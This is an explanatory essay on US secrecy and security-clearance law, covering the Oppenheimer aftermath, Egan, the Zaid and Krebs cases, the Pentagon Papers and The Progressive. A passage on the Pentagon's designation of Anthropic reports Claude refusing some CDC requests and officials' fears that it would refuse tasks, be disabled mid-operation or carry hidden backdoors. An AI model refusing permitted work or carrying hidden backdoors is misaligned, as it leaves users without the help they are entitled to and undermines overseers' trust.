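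Oppenheimer kept his job as director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton but lost his influence on nuclear policy. Hundreds of scientists at Los Alamos signed protests. Many physicists shunned Edward Teller, the hydrogen bomb's leading advocate, who had testified that he would feel safer with public matters in hands other than Oppenheimer's. Scientists did not resign en masse, and weapons research continued. Nobody can know how many advisers kept unpopular opinions to themselves afterwards.

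Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm, whose department inherited the AEC's weapons work, vacated the 1954 decision in December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death. She found that the commission had broken its own rules in a flawed process, and that more evidence of bias and unfairness had come out since. She did not decide whether Oppenheimer should have had a clearance. In *Oppenheimer*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2022) described him as "vacated but not vindicated".

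### Why judges stay out

Executive branch rules today usually give people who lose a clearance the right to see the reasons and appeal within the agency. The Supreme Court's ruling in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) makes it much harder to get a judge to reconsider the decision.

Thomas Egan was a laborer at a Navy submarine base in Washington State. The Navy denied him a clearance because of his criminal record and past drinking problems, then fired him because his job required one. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which reviews firings of civil servants. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to three, that the board could review whether the Navy had followed the proper procedure, but not whether it was right to deny the clearance.

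The Court reasoned that a clearance decision is a prediction about whether someone might compromise secrets, and that the agencies responsible for those secrets have the expertise to make that prediction. As National Law Review's *Security-Clearance Decisions and Employment Claims in the Space and Defense Sectors* explains, the justices found no clear sign that Congress wanted an outside body to reassess it. They also said nobody has a right to a clearance. An agency may refuse one over a modest doubt, so a person can lose a clearance without having done anything wrong, and an outsider would struggle to prove the doubt unreasonable.

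Egan's case was about the meaning of a statute and didn't involve a claim that the Navy had violated the Constitution. Four months later the Court considered such claims in *Webster v. Doe* (1988). The CIA had fired an employee, known in court as John Doe, after he told security officers that he was gay. Congress had allowed the agency's director to dismiss anyone whenever he thought it "necessary or advisable in the interests of the United States". The Court held that this wording gave judges no standard for deciding whether the firing was wise, so Doe couldn't challenge it as an abuse of discretion. But he could argue that it violated his constitutional rights, because Congress must say so clearly if it wants to stop courts from hearing constitutional claims.

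Because *Webster* involved a firing and *Egan* a clearance, lower courts have disagreed about whether they can hear a claim that an agency revoked a clearance to punish speech. Like Doe's, this is a constitutional claim, but a judge may be unable to decide it without asking why the agency distrusted the person, a question *Egan* leaves to the executive branch. Courts are more willing to hear claims they can resolve without answering that question, such as a complaint about something an employer did separately from the revocation.

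Kelli-Ann Reilly's lawsuit shows how much *Egan* can block. Reilly, an FBI financial analyst for 26 years, told her supervisor after the 2020 election that she thought there had been irregularities and that judges might overturn the result, according to her complaint. The FBI suspended her clearance within a month, put her on unpaid leave and later revoked the clearance. Reason's *Plaintiff Can't Litigate Claim That "Security Clearance Process" Was Used* (2026) reprints the opinion of Judge Kyle Dudek, who called the allegations "profoundly troubling" but dismissed the case. In his circuit, *Egan* covers even the early stages of a clearance investigation.

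Other courts describe the limit differently. In April 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, ruled against a former Department of Homeland Security worker but called *Egan* a "nonjurisdictional limit", according to Bloomberg Law's *Former DHS Worker’s Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied* (2026). That means judges have the power to hear such a case, even if *Egan* then prevents them from reviewing the security decision.

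### Krebs, SentinelOne and Mark Zaid

In a memorandum of April 9, 2025, President Trump suspended the security clearances of people at SentinelOne, a cybersecurity company, because Chris Krebs was a senior executive there. Krebs had led the government's cybersecurity agency during the 2020 election and had publicly said that the election was secure. Trump fired him that November. The 2025 memorandum also revoked any clearance Krebs held, ordered an investigation of his time in government, and suspended clearances at other organizations associated with him. The suspensions were to last until officials had reviewed the clearances.

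The memorandum did not accuse any other SentinelOne employee of mishandling secrets. The company said that it would cooperate with the review, that fewer than 10 of its employees held clearances, and that it expected no material effect on its business. Krebs resigned a week later, saying the fight was his, not the company's. When Reuters asked dozens of cybersecurity companies and industry groups about the memorandum, almost none would comment.

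SentinelOne lost little because it had so few cleared employees. A company with hundreds of engineers on classified projects would have much more to lose, so its managers would have a strong reason to avoid employing outspoken people. Following the security rules more carefully would do little to protect the company, since such a suspension has nothing to do with how it handles secrets.

Trump also targeted law firms that had opposed him or employed people who investigated him. Four firms sued over orders that suspended their lawyers' clearances, ended government contracts and barred staff from federal buildings. District judges blocked all four orders, according to the Associated Press' *Law firms urge appeals court to keep blocking Trump’s sanctions against them* (2026). Other firms settled in advance and promised free legal work worth hundreds of millions of dollars for causes the administration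 supported.

Mark Zaid's lawsuit is a cleaner test because it concerns only his clearance. Zaid is a lawyer who represents national security whistleblowers, including the intelligence officer whose complaint led to Trump's first impeachment. In March 2025 Trump ordered agencies to revoke the clearances of Zaid and others. According to ACLU of D.C.'s *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026), the others included Joe Biden, Kamala Harris, Hillary Clinton and New York's attorney general, Letitia James. Zaid sued that May.

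Judge Amir Ali ruled for Zaid in December. Bloomberg Government's *Judge Reinstates Whistleblower Lawyer Zaid’s Clearance* (2025) quotes Ali's description of the case as "the government's retribution against a lawyer because he represented whistleblowers". The government restored the clearance and appealed, but left open the possibility of revoking it again for new reasons, according to Law360's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President et al*.

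The same three D.C. Circuit judges heard the appeal and the law firms' case on May 14, 2026. Law & Crime's *Whistleblower attorney targeted by Trump appears before DC Circuit* describes how Zaid's lawyer, Abbe Lowell, tried to get around *Egan* by arguing that nobody had made the kind of judgment it protects. Zaid got no notice, investigation, interview or chance to appeal, and the president decided the outcome before any agency had reviewed him. If the judges accept this, a court could hear a case like Zaid's without weighing anyone's prediction about security risk. But an agency could avoid this argument next time by holding a short review and writing down a reason.

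The government argued that courts may not review the president's reasons at all. Its lawyer, Abhishek Kambli, said this would hold even if a president revoked a clearance because of someone's race or religion, or because the person refused to pay a $1 million bribe, according to Foretek (2026), in *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal*. Judge Cornelia Pillard asked about a future Democratic president who revokes the clearance of every lawyer with a Republican client. Kambli agreed that no court could review that either. He said the remedies were impeachment, elections and new laws, according to Law & Crime's *Trump DOJ stuns opponent with defense of law firm executive orders*.

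On November 19, Paul Clement, who represents the law firms, was still discussing what might happen if the judges split (Simson, 2026, *Law Firm Exec Order Case Could Go To High Court*). There is no sign of a ruling in Zaid's appeal either, so Ali's order remains in effect.

### The Pentagon designates Anthropic

The government can also hurt a company by barring its products from government work, as it did in 2026 to Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models. This procurement measure restricted what the Department of War and its contractors could buy and use. It did not determine whether anyone at Anthropic could see classified information, and the department had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

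According to the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law didn't account for the surveillance AI makes possible. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also made this case in public.

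On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. He also barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, even if unrelated to the military. The formal designation followed in March, under two statutes.

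Under Secretary Emil Michael gave the department's reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation, and that an AI model is a black box in which a supplier could hide biases or backdoors. He thought Anthropic was claiming a veto over operations by insisting on limits stricter than the law. He also cited an Anthropic executive's questions about how the military had used Claude during an operation, and the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

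Some of this would seriously concern any army. Commanders need to know in advance what their equipment will do, and nobody can fully inspect what a company has trained a model to do. A supplier that strongly objects to certain missions might build its objections into the next version of its model. Michael's reference to the press is much harder to defend on security grounds, and it became central to Anthropic's lawsuit in California.

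Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Congress requires challenges under one of the statutes to go directly to the D.C. Circuit. Judge Rita Lin decided the California case on August 27. By then the government had stopped claiming that Anthropic could interfere with Claude once it was running on military systems. Undisputed evidence showed that the company can't see, alter or shut down those copies, and that the department tests each new model before using it. Lin concluded that the government's only remaining reason specific to Anthropic was distrust, and that this distrust came mainly from the company's public statements.

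Her evidence about motive was strong. The restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone at the department calling them a security risk. The department threatened a designation only after the argument reached the newspapers. On March 4, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close here" on a contract. Government lawyers replied that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years, and that officials acted only when it rejected the contract term. Lin wasn't persuaded that the refusal alone would have led to the same punishment.

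Judge Lin held that the government had retaliated against protected speech, denied Anthropic notice and a chance to respond, and misused the statute. Courts give the government more leeway when it acts as an employer or customer, as the Fourth Circuit did in *Edgar v. Haines*. Lin thought the measures went far beyond managing a contract, but wrote that they would fail even under the more lenient test, for which she cited *Edgar*. She agreed that the department could choose another supplier, much as Rabi had said of Oppenheimer's consulting. She vacated the designation and barred the administration from enforcing the measures (Ahmadi, 2026, *Judge Says Pentagon Illegally Blacklisted Anthropic*).

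Four weeks later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas relied on the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, which had sometimes stopped it from doing what government users asked. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes his conclusion that the department could reasonably fear that a "critical defense system" would "fail to engage". On the First Amendment, he held that the department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company supported regulating AI.

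### Why the two courts disagreed

The judges differed partly because they applied different statutes. Lin applied a 2010 procurement law, in which Congress defined a supply chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. She read this as aimed at covert attacks, and an open disagreement about contract terms doesn't resemble one. Katsas applied a 2018 law that covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to disrupt its use. An American company that openly trains its model to refuse certain tasks fits that wording more easily. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that, on the court's reading, the government doesn't have to show hostile intent.

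Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought that even the 2018 law didn't go this far. She believed Congress was worried about threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries. She warned that contractors would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat.

Lin also reviewed more measures than the D.C. Circuit did, including Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, which the government's own lawyers admitted had no basis in statute. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion from the department's supply chain, so it could uphold that measure without ruling on the broader ones.

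But the courts also interpreted the same events differently. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Lin treated this as a mismatch that Anthropic had helped to fix, while Katsas thought such refusals supported the department's fears. Lin noted that the executive who asked about a military operation took no further action, and that Amodei had told the department the company had no objection. Katsas thought the episode left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

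The rulings are hard to reconcile on motive. Lin's account of the California designation is more convincing because officials listed Anthropic's statements to the press among their reasons for calling it a security threat. The D.C. Circuit is right that a customer may insist on a contract term and stop buying if the supplier refuses. That would explain a decision to stop buying Claude, but not why officials cited those statements.

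Both courts at least examined the government's reasons. *Egan* didn't prevent this, because neither case required a judge to decide whom to trust with secrets. If the department had instead revoked an Anthropic researcher's clearance for making the same arguments in public, that researcher might have fared no better than Reilly.

The September ruling matters more to Anthropic's customers, because the designation it upheld is still in force and contractors must keep Claude out of the defense work it covers. Anthropic has challenged the ruling, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In the California case, 38 people who work at major AI companies told Lin that punishing Anthropic would discourage professional debate about the dangers of AI among people like them, though they were willing to sign their names to that prediction.

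## The Pentagon Papers: what the Supreme Court decided in 1971

Newspapers don't hold security clearances that the government can revoke, so in June 1971 President Richard Nixon's administration asked a judge to stop the New York Times from publishing more of a secret history of the Vietnam War. According to *The Pentagon Papers Case* (Rudenstine, 1991), the federal government had never before used national security as grounds for trying to stop the press from publishing information it already had.

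The government lost in the Supreme Court fifteen days later. The Court decided only that officials had not justified an order blocking publication. It did not decide whether the newspapers or their source had committed a crime.

### From RAND to the front page

Defense Secretary Robert McNamara commissioned the history in June 1967, when he had come to doubt that the United States could win the war. He hoped it would help later officials avoid the same mistakes. A Pentagon team finished the work in January 1969. It filled 47 volumes and about 7,000 pages and was marked "Top Secret—Sensitive". The department made only 15 copies.

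Daniel Ellsberg, a former Marine and Defense Department official, had written much of the study's section on President John F. Kennedy's Vietnam policy. By 1969 he was working at the RAND Corporation, a think tank with close ties to the Pentagon, and he asked to see RAND's copies. Leslie Gelb, who had run the project, was reluctant to approve the request, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Pentagon Papers*. Ellsberg got access anyway and read the whole study, which hardened his opposition to the war. He then began photocopying it with help from Anthony Russo (Kobrick 2019, *The Pentagon Papers in the Federal Courts*).

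Ellsberg first urged Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, to read the study, and gave excerpts to several antiwar members of Congress, none of whom would release the study. In March 1971 he gave Neil Sheehan, a reporter at the Times, access to his photocopies. He held back four volumes about secret peace negotiations because he feared their release would give Nixon an excuse to halt the talks, according to the National Security Archive's *Brief for the United States (Secret Portion)*.

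The Times spent about three months studying the material and arguing about whether to use it. Its outside lawyers warned twice that publication would violate the espionage laws. At a meeting in April, the paper's own counsel, James Goodale, told his colleagues that everyone in the room might have taken part in a felony.

The first article appeared on Sunday, June 13. It reported that American forces had carried out secret raids on North Vietnam for months before August 1964, when Congress authorized a wider war in the Tonkin Gulf Resolution. Officials had drafted the resolution before the reported attacks on American ships that were supposed to justify it. By September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson's administration had concluded that it would have to bomb North Vietnam, while Johnson was campaigning on restraint.

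### Fifteen days in court

Nixon hadn't known the study existed, and at first he wanted to stay out of the matter. According to notes by his aide H.R. Haldeman, Nixon said on Sunday that the publication "doesn't hurt us", since it mostly embarrassed Kennedy and Johnson. By Monday afternoon he had changed his mind. Rudenstine concludes that Kissinger had made him afraid of looking weak. Robert Mardian, an assistant attorney general, had also argued that a criminal case would come too late to prevent damage. That evening the administration sent the Times a telegram asking it to stop publishing. The paper refused, and the government sued.

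| June 1971 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 15 | Judge Murray Gurfein, in New York, temporarily stops the Times after its third article |
| 18 | The Washington Post begins its own series, and Judge Gerhard Gesell, in Washington, refuses to stop it |
| 19 | Gurfein refuses a longer injunction but keeps his temporary order in place during the appeal; the D.C. Circuit temporarily stops the Post by two votes to one |
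| 21 | Gesell hears the government's evidence and refuses an injunction |
| 23 | The D.C. Circuit rules for the Post, 7–2; the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, sends the Times case back to Gurfein for more hearings, 5–3 |
| 25 | The Supreme Court agrees to hear both cases |
| 26 | The justices hear argument on a Saturday morning |
| 30 | The Court rules for the newspapers, 6–3 |

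Ellsberg had gone into hiding and was arranging for other newspapers to get copies. As the document kept appearing in new places, the government kept trying to stop it, and judges temporarily restrained the Boston Globe and the St. Louis Post-Dispatch too.

The Times told the Supreme Court that even a brief injunction against publication damages speech more than a criminal law does. An editor who breaks a criminal law will face a jury and may be acquitted, but one who disobeys an injunction can expect to be convicted of contempt.

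### What the unsigned opinion held

The U.S. Supreme Court (1971) decided *New York Times Co. v. United States* in an unsigned opinion of a few short paragraphs. Quoting earlier cases, the Court wrote that any prior restraint faces "a heavy presumption against its constitutional validity", and that the government therefore "carries a heavy burden of showing justification" for one. Judges Gurfein and Gesell and the D.C. Circuit had all found that the government had not met this burden. The Court agreed and lifted the restraints.

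The Court's unsigned opinion did not explain what the government would have to show to block publication, or discuss what was in the documents. Six justices agreed that the government had not met its burden, but for different reasons, and all nine wrote separate opinions.

### The nine opinions

Hugo Black and William Douglas thought that judges could never stop a newspaper from publishing the news. Black wrote that every moment the restraints continued was a "flagrant, indefensible, and continuing violation of the First Amendment." Douglas wrote that the amendment left no room for government restraint of the press, but he did not decide what Congress might do in a declared war, because it had never declared war in Vietnam.

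William Brennan would have allowed an injunction in very rare cases. He relied on *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), in which the Court had suggested that the government could prevent publication of a troopship's sailing date in wartime. Brennan wanted proof that publication would "inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause something comparable to endangering a ship already at sea. Officials had told the courts only that publication "could" or "might" cause harm. He applied the same test to temporary orders meant to give judges time to consider the case, so in his view every restraint in the case had been unconstitutional.

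Potter Stewart and Byron White cast the deciding votes for the newspapers, although both expected publication to do harm. White had examined the documents that officials considered most sensitive and was confident that their release would do "substantial damage to public interests". Stewart was convinced that the government was right that some of the documents should not be published, but he wrote that he could not say disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people".

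Sims (1993), in *Triangulating the Boundaries of the Pentagon Papers*, considers Stewart's sentence the likely test for future injunctions. But only White joined Stewart's opinion. Even counting Brennan, whose test was stricter, only three justices based their decisions on how strong the evidence of harm was.

Thurgood Marshall thought the real issue was whether Congress or the courts made the law. In 1917 Congress had refused to let the president ban the publication of defense information in a national emergency. In 1957 it had rejected a proposal to make it a crime for anyone to willfully disclose information marked secret or top secret. Marshall wrote that judges could not give the president a power that Congress had twice declined to grant. White also found the government's case inadequate, "at least in the absence of" clear authorization from Congress.

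Chief Justice Warren Burger, John Marshall Harlan and Harry Blackmun dissented, mainly because the cases had been rushed. Harlan noted that the record in the Times case had reached the Court the evening before the argument, and the briefs less than two hours before it. "We do not know the facts of the cases," Burger wrote. He was annoyed that the Times had kept the documents for months and then expected the courts to rule in days, and he thought it should have reported the stolen papers to the authorities. Blackmun was content for the newspapers to publish most of the study but wanted more time to consider the few documents officials had singled out.

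They had a point about the facts. Brennan later told Rudenstine that he had spent about three hours with the study on the night before the argument, and that White had studied it too. He couldn't remember seeing any other justice there, and probably only those two had examined the documents when the Court voted. But delay also did harm. On June 16, the day after Gurfein's first order, the Senate voted down a deadline for ending the war while the order kept the Times from printing the rest of its series.

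In his second, much broader argument, Harlan said judges should check only that the subject fell within the president's power over foreign relations, and that the secretary of state or defense had personally concluded that disclosure would irreparably harm national security. They could not ask whether the secretary was right. This would have let the government win almost any case against a newspaper in which a cabinet secretary was willing to sign a statement. The Court later took a similar approach to security clearances in *Egan*.

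### What the Court left open

Congress could still pass a law authorizing injunctions. Stewart wrote that the courts would then have to decide whether the law was constitutional. He, White and Marshall did not say that it would be unconstitutional, and the three dissenters would have needed only two of their votes to uphold it. In 1979 the government relied on a statute, the Atomic Energy Act, when it sued The Progressive magazine.

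The government could also return to court with better evidence. Proof that publication would reveal the location of troops about to go into battle would probably have satisfied Brennan and Stewart. Only Black and Douglas ruled out an injunction whatever the proof.

White spent much of his opinion on criminal prosecution. He wrote that the government's failure to justify an injunction did not rule out a conviction after publication. He pointed to section 798 of the criminal code, which expressly forbids publishing classified information about codes and communications intelligence. He wrote that he "would have no difficulty in sustaining convictions" under such laws, even on facts that would not justify a prior restraint.

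The broader section 793(e) of the Espionage Act was harder to interpret. It punishes anyone who has national defense information without authority and willfully "communicates" it to a person not entitled to receive it. Gurfein had held that this did not cover newspapers, because Congress used the word "publish" in other sections of the act but not in this one. Douglas agreed. White took no position, but noted that the section also punishes people who merely keep such documents instead of handing them over to the government.

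Stewart joined White's opinion, and Burger and Blackmun wrote that they largely agreed with his comments on criminal penalties. Four justices therefore seemed open to letting the government prosecute a newspaper, but their comments were not binding because no newspaper had been charged. That summer the administration began a grand jury investigation into how the Times had obtained the study, but prosecutors never charged the paper.

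### The trial of Ellsberg and Russo

A federal grand jury in Los Angeles indicted Ellsberg for theft and espionage in late June, just before the Supreme Court ruled. Later that year prosecutors added charges and named Russo as a co-conspirator. The newspapers' victory did not block the prosecution, because the Court had considered only whether a judge could stop publication.

The trial began in January 1973 before Judge Matthew Byrne. After about three months, prosecutors told him that a White House unit, nicknamed the Plumbers because its job was to stop leaks, had broken into the office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist to look for his records. The CIA had given the unit disguises and photographic equipment, and had prepared two psychological profiles of Ellsberg for it.

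A newspaper revealed that during the trial Judge Byrne had met with John Ehrlichman, a senior Nixon aide, to discuss an offer to become director of the FBI. Byrne refused to dismiss the case over this. Then, after both sides had finished presenting their evidence, the government disclosed that it had secretly recorded Ellsberg's conversations. It could not find the tapes, logs or authorizations, so nobody could tell whether the recordings had influenced the prosecution.

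On May 11, 1973, Byrne dismissed all the charges and barred a second trial. He said that "bizarre events have incurably infected the prosecution of this case" and that he would have preferred to see the factual and legal issues decided.

The jury therefore never considered whether Ellsberg and Russo were guilty, and no appeals court ruled on whether the Espionage Act covers someone who gives secrets to the press to inform the public. Ellsberg went free because of officials' misconduct, so his case could not help a later source whose prosecutors behaved properly.

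### Did the disclosure do any harm?

People often say that the Pentagon Papers hurt only the reputations of the officials who appear in them. The most persuasive witness is Erwin Griswold, who argued the government's side in the Supreme Court as solicitor general. The National Security Archive's *Supreme Court Briefs and Opinions* quotes a 1989 article in which he said he had "never seen any trace of a threat to the national security from the publication." He added that people who classify documents mostly worry about embarrassing the government.

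Griswold had partly conceded this in 1971, when he told the justices that there was "massive" overclassification. But he also said that publishing 11 specific items in the study would do great and irreparable harm. He listed them in a sealed brief, most of which is now public, and the National Security Archive has compared his claims with the documents.

Most of Griswold's claims look weak. He first cited the four volumes on peace negotiations, saying their publication would offend foreign intermediaries and close off channels for ending the war. Ellsberg had held those volumes back, but the government said it didn't know exactly what had leaked, so the courts assumed that all 47 volumes had. Griswold also wrote that the study named CIA agents still active in Southeast Asia, but the only clandestine officer it identified had left the agency by 1971. He warned about 1961 military plans for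 Laos, which the government published in full in its own edition of the study. Official censors removed a sensitive footnote about Soviet weapons from one page of that edition but left the identical footnote on another.

The archive's researchers had the benefit of hindsight, and they oppose excessive secrecy. Sims, who also studied the sealed brief, found many of the claims plainly inadequate but thought a few had substance. Rudenstine is more sympathetic to the government. He argues that its fears about lives, intelligence and diplomacy were serious and plausible, and that this made the newspapers' victory remarkable.

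Rudenstine also reports a 1988 interview in which Griswold said the press had never published the items he listed in the sealed brief. This weakens Griswold's later testimony. If the items were never published, the lack of visible damage shows that the published material was fairly harmless, but is poor evidence about the passages that worried him most.

Some officials still believed that the newspapers had done damage. Melvin Laird, Nixon's defense secretary, said years later that about a dozen paragraphs revealed intelligence sources and that some had appeared in print, but he wouldn't say which. Mardian explained that a dull report could give a source away. If it showed that the Americans knew about a troop movement within minutes, the enemy could work out how they had learned of it.

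This kind of harm can be almost impossible for outsiders to see. An informant stops talking, or a foreign diplomat declines to carry the next message, and neither explains why in public. An official who traced the loss to a newspaper article would have to reveal another secret to prove it. Griswold wrote in his brief, for example, that a discussion about prisoners of war would probably go no further because of what the newspapers had already printed, but he did not name the other party.

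Secrecy even hindered the government's own case. Before the first hearing in New York, government lawyers asked the Pentagon and State Department witnesses which documents would be dangerous to publish. The Defense Department's general counsel replied that the witnesses couldn't tell them because the information was classified. The witnesses became more helpful only after Judge Gurfein had ruled against the government.

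The leak probably did little damage, and much less than Stewart and White expected when they voted. The government declassified nearly all of the negotiating volumes in 1978, and they contained none of the insults to South Korea, Thailand and Australia that Griswold had feared. A lack of public evidence does not prove that nobody was hurt, but officials could use that argument to defend any secret, and here they have had decades to produce an example.

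That conclusion applies to a history that ended in 1968. Griswold made exceptions for details of weapons systems and for plans and negotiations still under way. The later leaks that the Hudson Institute (2010) complained about included one about the National Security Agency's surveillance of al-Qaeda's communications, which was meant to find people who were still planning attacks. The Pentagon Papers are a poor guide to what happens when a newspaper reveals an active program like that one.

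### The source and the publisher

The justices who ruled for the newspapers expected the government to protect its secrets in other ways. Stewart wrote that the executive branch had the duty to keep its own information secure. Marshall saw no dispute about the president's power to discipline employees who disclose it. The Times based its case partly on this control over employees, telling the Court that the country had protected secret information without censorship by "safeguarding it at the source".

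As a result, a newspaper can usually print a secret document, but the person who supplied it can go to prison, as several sources have since. The source's promise of secrecy partly justifies this difference, but most of the legal risk falls on the person who made the story possible. When the Times resumed its series right after the ruling, Ellsberg was already under indictment.

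## Secrecy for people without clearances: The Progressive and the cryptographers

In 1979 the government sued over an article in The Progressive in which a freelance journalist explained how a hydrogen bomb works. In the same years, officials tried to slow down university mathematicians who were inventing new codes. Unlike Ellsberg, neither the journalist nor the mathematicians were passing on government files, so officials had to rely on laws that cover certain kinds of knowledge regardless of who produces it.

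### Secret from birth

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress rewrote in 1954, defines Restricted Data as "all data" on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material (mostly plutonium and enriched uranium); and the use of that material to produce energy. The only exception is data the government has declassified or otherwise removed from the category.

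Unlike the ordinary classification rules, this definition covers data that the government doesn't own or control and may not know about. A physicist who works out a new warhead design at home has created Restricted Data. Lawyers call the idea "born secret" or "born classified", though neither phrase is in the act.

The Atomic Energy Act punishes people who disclose Restricted Data in order to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, or who have reason to believe that the disclosure will be used that way. Coming up with such information is not itself a crime. The act also lets the attorney general ask a court for an injunction before anyone breaks the law.

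The Energy Department has publicly used its power to classify private research at least once. In 2001 it classified parts of a laser process for enriching uranium that an Australian company, Silex Systems, had developed without American government money.

### The hydrogen bomb article

Howard Morland was a former Air Force pilot with little scientific training. In 1978 The Progressive, a small left-wing monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, commissioned him to write about nuclear weapons secrecy. He read encyclopedias and textbooks, toured weapons plants with the Energy Department's permission and questioned the people he met there. He said he never saw a classified document. From this research he worked out how a fission bomb sets off a separate fusion stage, which officials considered the central secret of the hydrogen bomb. Morland and his editors wanted to show that secrecy kept citizens out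 of the debate about weapons while hiding little from foreign governments.

The magazine sent the material to the Energy Department to check its accuracy. Officials replied that it contained Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite it. The editors refused, and the government sued in March 1979.

The secretaries of state and defense swore that publication would help more countries get hydrogen bombs. Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate who had worked on the American bomb, swore that a sizeable part of the article was Restricted Data and that the processes it described were not in the public literature. The magazine's physicists, some of them from Argonne National Laboratory, a government research center, argued that a competent scientist could work out the design from published sources, including an encyclopedia article by Edward Teller, who had helped invent it.

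The government conceded that some of Morland's information was already public, but argued that the article's core was new and that scattered public facts can become dangerous when combined. Some of the evidence was secret. The magazine's lawyers accepted clearances to read it, but Morland and his editors refused them, so they couldn't see some of their own lawyers' arguments.

Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction on March 26. He wrote in *United States v. The Progressive* (1979) that the article might help a medium-sized country develop a hydrogen bomb faster by steering it away from approaches that don't work, though it was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since building the bomb takes a large industry and many skilled scientists.

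Warren gave three reasons why the case differed from that of the Pentagon Papers. Those documents were historical, the government had not shown that they would do much harm beyond embarrassment, and no statute had authorized an injunction. He found that Morland's article met the test in the Atomic Energy Act and the much stricter constitutional standard the justices had discussed in 1971. He saw no reason why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy.

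Warren then reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would seriously damage the freedom of the press, but wrongly allowing it might "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all." He was right that the second mistake would be worse and couldn't be undone, but he gave little weight to how unlikely such a catastrophe was. Five countries already had hydrogen bombs, and the government didn't have to show how much time the article would save a sixth. A judge who reasons this way could stop almost any publication on a frightening enough subject.

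While the magazine appealed, the secret turned up elsewhere. In May a researcher working with the American Civil Liberties Union found detailed weapons reports on the open shelves of the public library at Los Alamos. The government said it had declassified them by mistake, and Warren kept the injunction in place. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, then described the design in a long letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. On September 15 the government got a temporary order against the Daily Californian, a student newspaper in Berkeley. The next day the Madison Press Connection printed Hansen's letter.

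The government dropped the case on September 17, four days after the federal appeals court in Chicago heard arguments, so the court never ruled. The Progressive published the article in its November issue, and Morland printed a correction in the next issue because he had got part of the design wrong.

Warren's order kept the article out of print for more than six months, but it was a trial judge's preliminary ruling, which no other court has to follow. No appeals court has decided whether Congress can make a private person's ideas secret from birth. There is no public evidence that any country built a hydrogen bomb using Morland's article, but the weapons programs that might have used it are secret, so any such use might not have become public.

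### A letter to the engineers

Until the 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had little competition from academics. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford described public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met exchange secret messages. The next year Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT found a practical way to do it, now called RSA after their initials.

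In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which published many of the new papers. He warned that its authors and conference speakers might be breaking the arms export rules. The rules treated encryption equipment as a munition and also covered technical data about it, so a talk with foreigners in the audience could count as an export. Meyer wrote as a private member of the institute, but reporters soon discovered that he worked for the NSA. The agency said he had acted on his own, and a Senate committee that investigated agreed.

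The letter still led the MIT group to stop mailing out copies of its paper for several months. At a conference that October, Hellman presented two students' papers himself while the students stood next to him. Stanford's lawyer had advised him to give the talks because the university could more easily defend a professor than a student.

In May 1978 the Justice Department's lawyers concluded that the rules were unconstitutional where they required private scientists to get a license before publishing cryptographic ideas. The government didn't publicize this advice, so for the next two years researchers continued to worry that it could require these licenses.

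### How an inventor receives a secrecy order

A different law restricted George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. He had designed an encryption device with a student and applied for a patent. In April 1978 he received an order not to discuss the invention, under threat of two years in prison and a $10,000 fine.

The order came under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. Patent Office staff screen new applications and show the sensitive ones to defense agencies. If an agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the commissioner of patents must order the inventor to keep the invention secret and must withhold the patent. An order lasts up to a year, but the agency can renew it every year without limit. The inventor can appeal to the secretary of commerce and claim compensation. An inventor who discloses the invention anyway can lose any right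 to the patent and face prosecution.

The act applies even to inventions the government didn't pay for, but only if someone has filed a patent application for them. If Davida hadn't applied for a patent, he could have published his design without hearing from the Patent Office.

His chancellor, Werner Baum, protested in public, and the government withdrew the order that June. Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, later described it as a bureaucratic error. In early 1987 the Patent Office mistakenly issued a similar order on an identification method that Shamir and two colleagues had developed in Israel. They had already lectured on it in several countries, and the government soon withdrew that order too.

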